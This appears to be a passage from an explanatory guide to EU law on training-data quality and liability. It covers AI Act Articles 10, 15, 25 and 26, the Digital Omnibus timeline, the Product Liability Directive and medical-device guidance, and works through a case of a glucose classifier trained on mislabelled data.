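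Most of the duties fall on the provider. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 89*, covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider is usually the caller's employer. But if a hospital pays a consultancy to train a classifier and uses it under its own name, the hospital is the provider, even though the consultancy's analyst passed the data to the learner. Wang and colleagues point out that data practitioners may not be legally liable for breaches, although they handle the data directly.

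A hospital that buys a finished classifier can also become its provider later. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if the hospital puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Retraining a bought classifier on the hospital's own records could count as a substantial modification. The original provider must then help, for instance by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

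### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, therefore postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates in the official text match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

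| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, however, the provider and the deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

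The Commission may also reduce the duties for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where the law on a regulated product already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including those on training data.

### How free of errors the data must be

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant to the system's purpose and representative enough for it. Judged by the same purpose, the data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". *Recital 67* (Mishcon de Reya) extends this standard to labels, but recitals only explain the law and are not binding.

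The original proposal for the EU AI Act required data to be free of errors, without qualification, which no table of readings from a real glucose meter could satisfy. A later draft required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors", according to *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts. A provider could have met that standard with a suitable check, even if the check missed some errors.

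The final version is stricter than the draft that required vetting, because a provider that found wrong labels and left them in would have vetted the data but not made it as free of errors as possible. It is weaker than the original proposal, because an error nobody could have found does not violate it. The European Commission's summary of the article leaves out the qualification and describes the datasets as "free of errors", but the summary is not legally binding.

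The article does not define "possible" or mention cost, and a specialist could re-examine all 10,000 people in the glucose table if somebody paid for it. But the article requires data management practices "appropriate for the intended purpose", which suggests that a provider can do less where mistakes matter less, though no court has yet had to decide how much less.

The reference to purpose might also excuse some errors. Random label flips, for example, can leave the best glucose cut-off unchanged, so a provider could argue that such labels are good enough for training. The same flips in the testing data would still make the provider's accuracy figures wrong.

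A provider may still be able to find an error that automatic checks cannot detect. In the case of the outdated sheet, asking the laboratory one question would have revealed the error. A provider that ran only automatic checks would therefore have trouble arguing that it had done its best. Holding back some of the laboratory's rows for testing would not help its case, because the standard also applies to testing data.

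The provider's duties go beyond wrong entries. Article 10 lists practices that its data management must cover, and several would apply to faults in earlier examples:

| What the provider must consider | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data | An image collection whose labels nobody can trace |
| Labelling and cleaning | Labels from an outdated sheet |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Health care cost used as a measure of need |
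| Gaps and shortcomings | Crashes so violent that they destroyed the recorder |
| The setting in which the system will be used | Training on one glucose meter and use on another |

The third row is the most useful for proxy labels because it requires the provider to state what each column is meant to represent. An auditor could then dispute a statement such as "we assume that cost represents need", even if every recorded cost was correct. Data from several sources can meet the standard in combination. This makes sense for representativeness, since two hospitals' records may together cover a population that neither covers alone, but merging tables does not usually remove wrong labels.

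Under the Omnibus, small companies may simplify their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. The sentence on errors did not change, and it applies to them in full.

The General Data Protection Regulation already applies to data about identifiable people, whatever the risk, and requires such data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Wang and colleagues note that this requirement is hard to turn into something a data team can measure, and several practitioners Wang and Groth interviewed had similar trouble with legal principles. The regulation would not cover a properly anonymised dataset.

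### Tampered training data

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be resilient against outsiders who try to change its results by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning").

The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider some discretion, and the article does not require the provider to guarantee that every row is genuine. Comparing a downloaded file with its published checksum would be easy to justify. The article gives no figure for how many images an expert should relabel to look for tampering.

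Under the Omnibus, a product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so a diagnostic classifier cannot normally comply this way.

### Sellers of data and makers of tools

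The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties. The Act does not directly require a data producer to supply correct labels.

A firm that labels images for the provider supplies a service, so the rule seems to cover it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a laboratory that sells a finished table, because the list does not mention data. If the table counts as a component, the agreement should presumably cover how the laboratory chose its labels, since the provider needs to know this to comply with Article 10.

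The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaking this rule. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. But the new entry refers to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a firm that only supplies components. The provider could therefore be fined for a missing agreement when the laboratory could not.

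Under Article 25, people who publish a tool or component, other than a general-purpose AI model, under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement with the providers who use it. So the contributors to scikit-learn have no duty under this article towards a company that trains a diagnostic classifier with it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page adds that developers should be encouraged to document their work, for instance with data sheets that describe a dataset's contents.

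The company can't avoid its own duties the same way, by publishing the diagnostic classifier under an open licence. The Act excludes many open-source AI systems, but not those on the market as high-risk systems, as the Linux Foundation's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains. Article 10 would therefore still apply to the classifier.

### What the deployer must watch

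A hospital that only uses a finished classifier has no duty under the AI Act to check its training data. Its duty concerns input data, which the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits to the data from which a system produces an output. This includes a new patient's glucose reading but not the rows of the training set.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Unlike the rule for training data, this one does not mention errors. But the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, so a hospital that enters readings in mmol/L when the instructions specify mg/dL is still breaking the rules.

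The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. The hospital would have such a reason if follow-up tests kept showing that patients with readings between 120 and 126 do not have the condition, even if it had never seen the training table.

### Compensation for injured patients

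The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives some misdiagnosed patients a claim for damages, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage they suffered. Software counts as a product, and its developer, including the provider of an AI system, counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can therefore be liable even if it checked its data thoroughly. Failing to check the data does not make it liable unless a defect injures someone.

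A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a wrong answer does not always mean a defect. The cheap glucose meter, for instance, would make some errors however good the training data were. A court would have to decide whether patients were entitled to expect fewer.

The damage must also be of a kind the directive covers, which includes physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm but not worry alone. Someone whom the classifier wrongly flags at 122 mg/dL could have a claim if unnecessary treatment injured them, but probably not if they only had to take a second test.

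Neglecting a check may still make the defect easier to prove. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, the court must presume that the product is defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Once Article 10 of the AI Act applies, a patient could argue that it is such a requirement. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which might include its records on training data, and presume a defect if it refuses.

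The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would not cover the outdated sheet, since the current cut-off was available to anyone who looked. It might cover an error that no expert could have found, but member states can restrict the defence, so this may depend on the country.

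The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a library into its product is liable for defects the library causes, but the library's volunteers are not. If the library silently filled missing readings with zeros, the company could have to compensate patients for a fault its own staff did not introduce.

The directive is less clear about whether a company that sells data is liable. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, and a component may be intangible. But according to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, and a table of glucose readings looks more like information than software.

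A patient may also be able to sue for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed common EU rules for such claims involving AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What contracts can change

Scikit-learn comes with the three-clause BSD licence, which many open-source projects use. The contributors provide the software "as is", with no warranty that it suits a particular purpose, and exclude liability for damage even if they had been warned that it might occur. This leaves the caller to bear any loss, but the licence contains nothing about training data and so imposes no duty to check it.

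The company that uses the library accepts these terms, but its patients do not. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive.

The terms for buying a dataset are more open to negotiation. A company could ask the laboratory to guarantee that its labels follow the 126 cut-off, and to cover the company's losses if they don't. If the company buys the dataset without a guarantee, it will probably bear those losses itself. Either way it keeps its duties as provider, though the AI Act allows the parties to allocate these duties by contract when one company puts its name on another's high-risk system.

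Some companies run the learner for their customers. In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is, train it further on their own examples. It said it would screen these examples for unsafe content with automated moderation tools. Its November 2023 business terms made customers responsible for the data they submitted and for judging whether the output was accurate enough for their purpose. This screening might block a dataset full of threats, but it would not detect a diagnosis based on an old cut-off.

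### Medical devices

Makers of medical software have a legal duty even before 2028, because the EU's rules on medical devices already require them to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation. These rules do not specify how to check a training label, but regulators have published guidance that comes closer to doing so.

In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator issued ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their work, published its own version in January 2025. Neither document is binding.

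Both versions include a principle about the reference standard, the method that determines the correct answer for each patient. The 2021 version recommends that developers use the best available methods and understand the limitations of the reference. The 2025 version recommends a reference standard that is fit for purpose, and the outdated sheet would meet neither recommendation.

Another principle is that training and test data should be independent. Under the 2021 version, developers should consider every source of dependence between the two, including patients, sites and how the data were collected. A developer who followed this principle would look for test data from another site rather than only hold back some of one laboratory's rows. Data from a laboratory that used the current cut-off would have exposed the fault.

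The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, goes into more detail. It recommends that manufacturers describe in their applications how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. To describe this honestly, a manufacturer would have to ask the laboratory how it made its diagnoses.

### A hospital supplier with mislabelled data

Suppose a company buys the laboratory's table of 10,000 people. The seller promises in its description that the labels follow the current definition, but they come from the outdated sheet. The company trains a scikit-learn classifier on the table and obtains the 120 cut-off. An outside assessor misses the fault, and the company launches the product in the EU in October 2028. A hospital uses it on a patient with a reading of 122. A doctor relies on the result and prescribes a drug that injures the patient.

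| Party | Duty to check the data | Liability for the injury |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes, under the AI Act and medical device law | Yes, if the classifier is defective and caused the injury |
| The laboratory | Mainly what its contract requires | To the company under the contract; to the patient, unclear |
| Scikit-learn's contributors | None under the AI Act | None under the directive if their work is non-commercial |
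| The hospital | Only for input data it controls, though it must monitor results | Under national law, usually if somebody was careless |

The company has very probably broken Article 10. A spot check of seven positive labels would almost certainly have exposed the problem, so better data were clearly possible. The seller's promise does not change this, although a court or regulator might consider it when setting a penalty.

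The case would be harder if the labels came from specialists who each made occasional, unpredictable mistakes. The company might have relabelled 300 rows, found two errors and corrected them, knowing that others probably remained. Article 10 does not settle whether it should then have relabelled the other 9,700.

The patient does not have to show that the company was careless. The company might blame the doctor for not repeating the test, but the directive does not reduce its liability when someone else contributed to the damage. It could still argue that the classifier did not cause the injury because the doctor would have prescribed the drug anyway. If the company has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the laboratory for the false description, unless the contract limits such claims.

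The launch date changes the duty to check but may not change the liability:

| Launch of the model and sale to the hospital | Article 10 applies | New liability rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | No, unless the design later changes significantly | No, the 1985 directive applies |
| October 2027 | No, unless the design later changes significantly | Yes |
| October 2028 | Yes | Yes |

If the company launched in 2027, it could owe the patient compensation without Article 10 ever having required it to check the labels. If it was selling to public authorities, it would have to comply by August 2030, but the Omnibus does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

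Suppose the company discovers the mistake in 2029, corrects the labels and retrains. The cut-off moves from 120 to 126, and the classifier gives a different answer for 6.2 per cent of people. If this counts as a significant change in design, the corrected version must meet Article 10 and the Act's other high-risk requirements, which the faulty version did not have to meet. The Omnibus does not settle whether new labels alone count as such a change.
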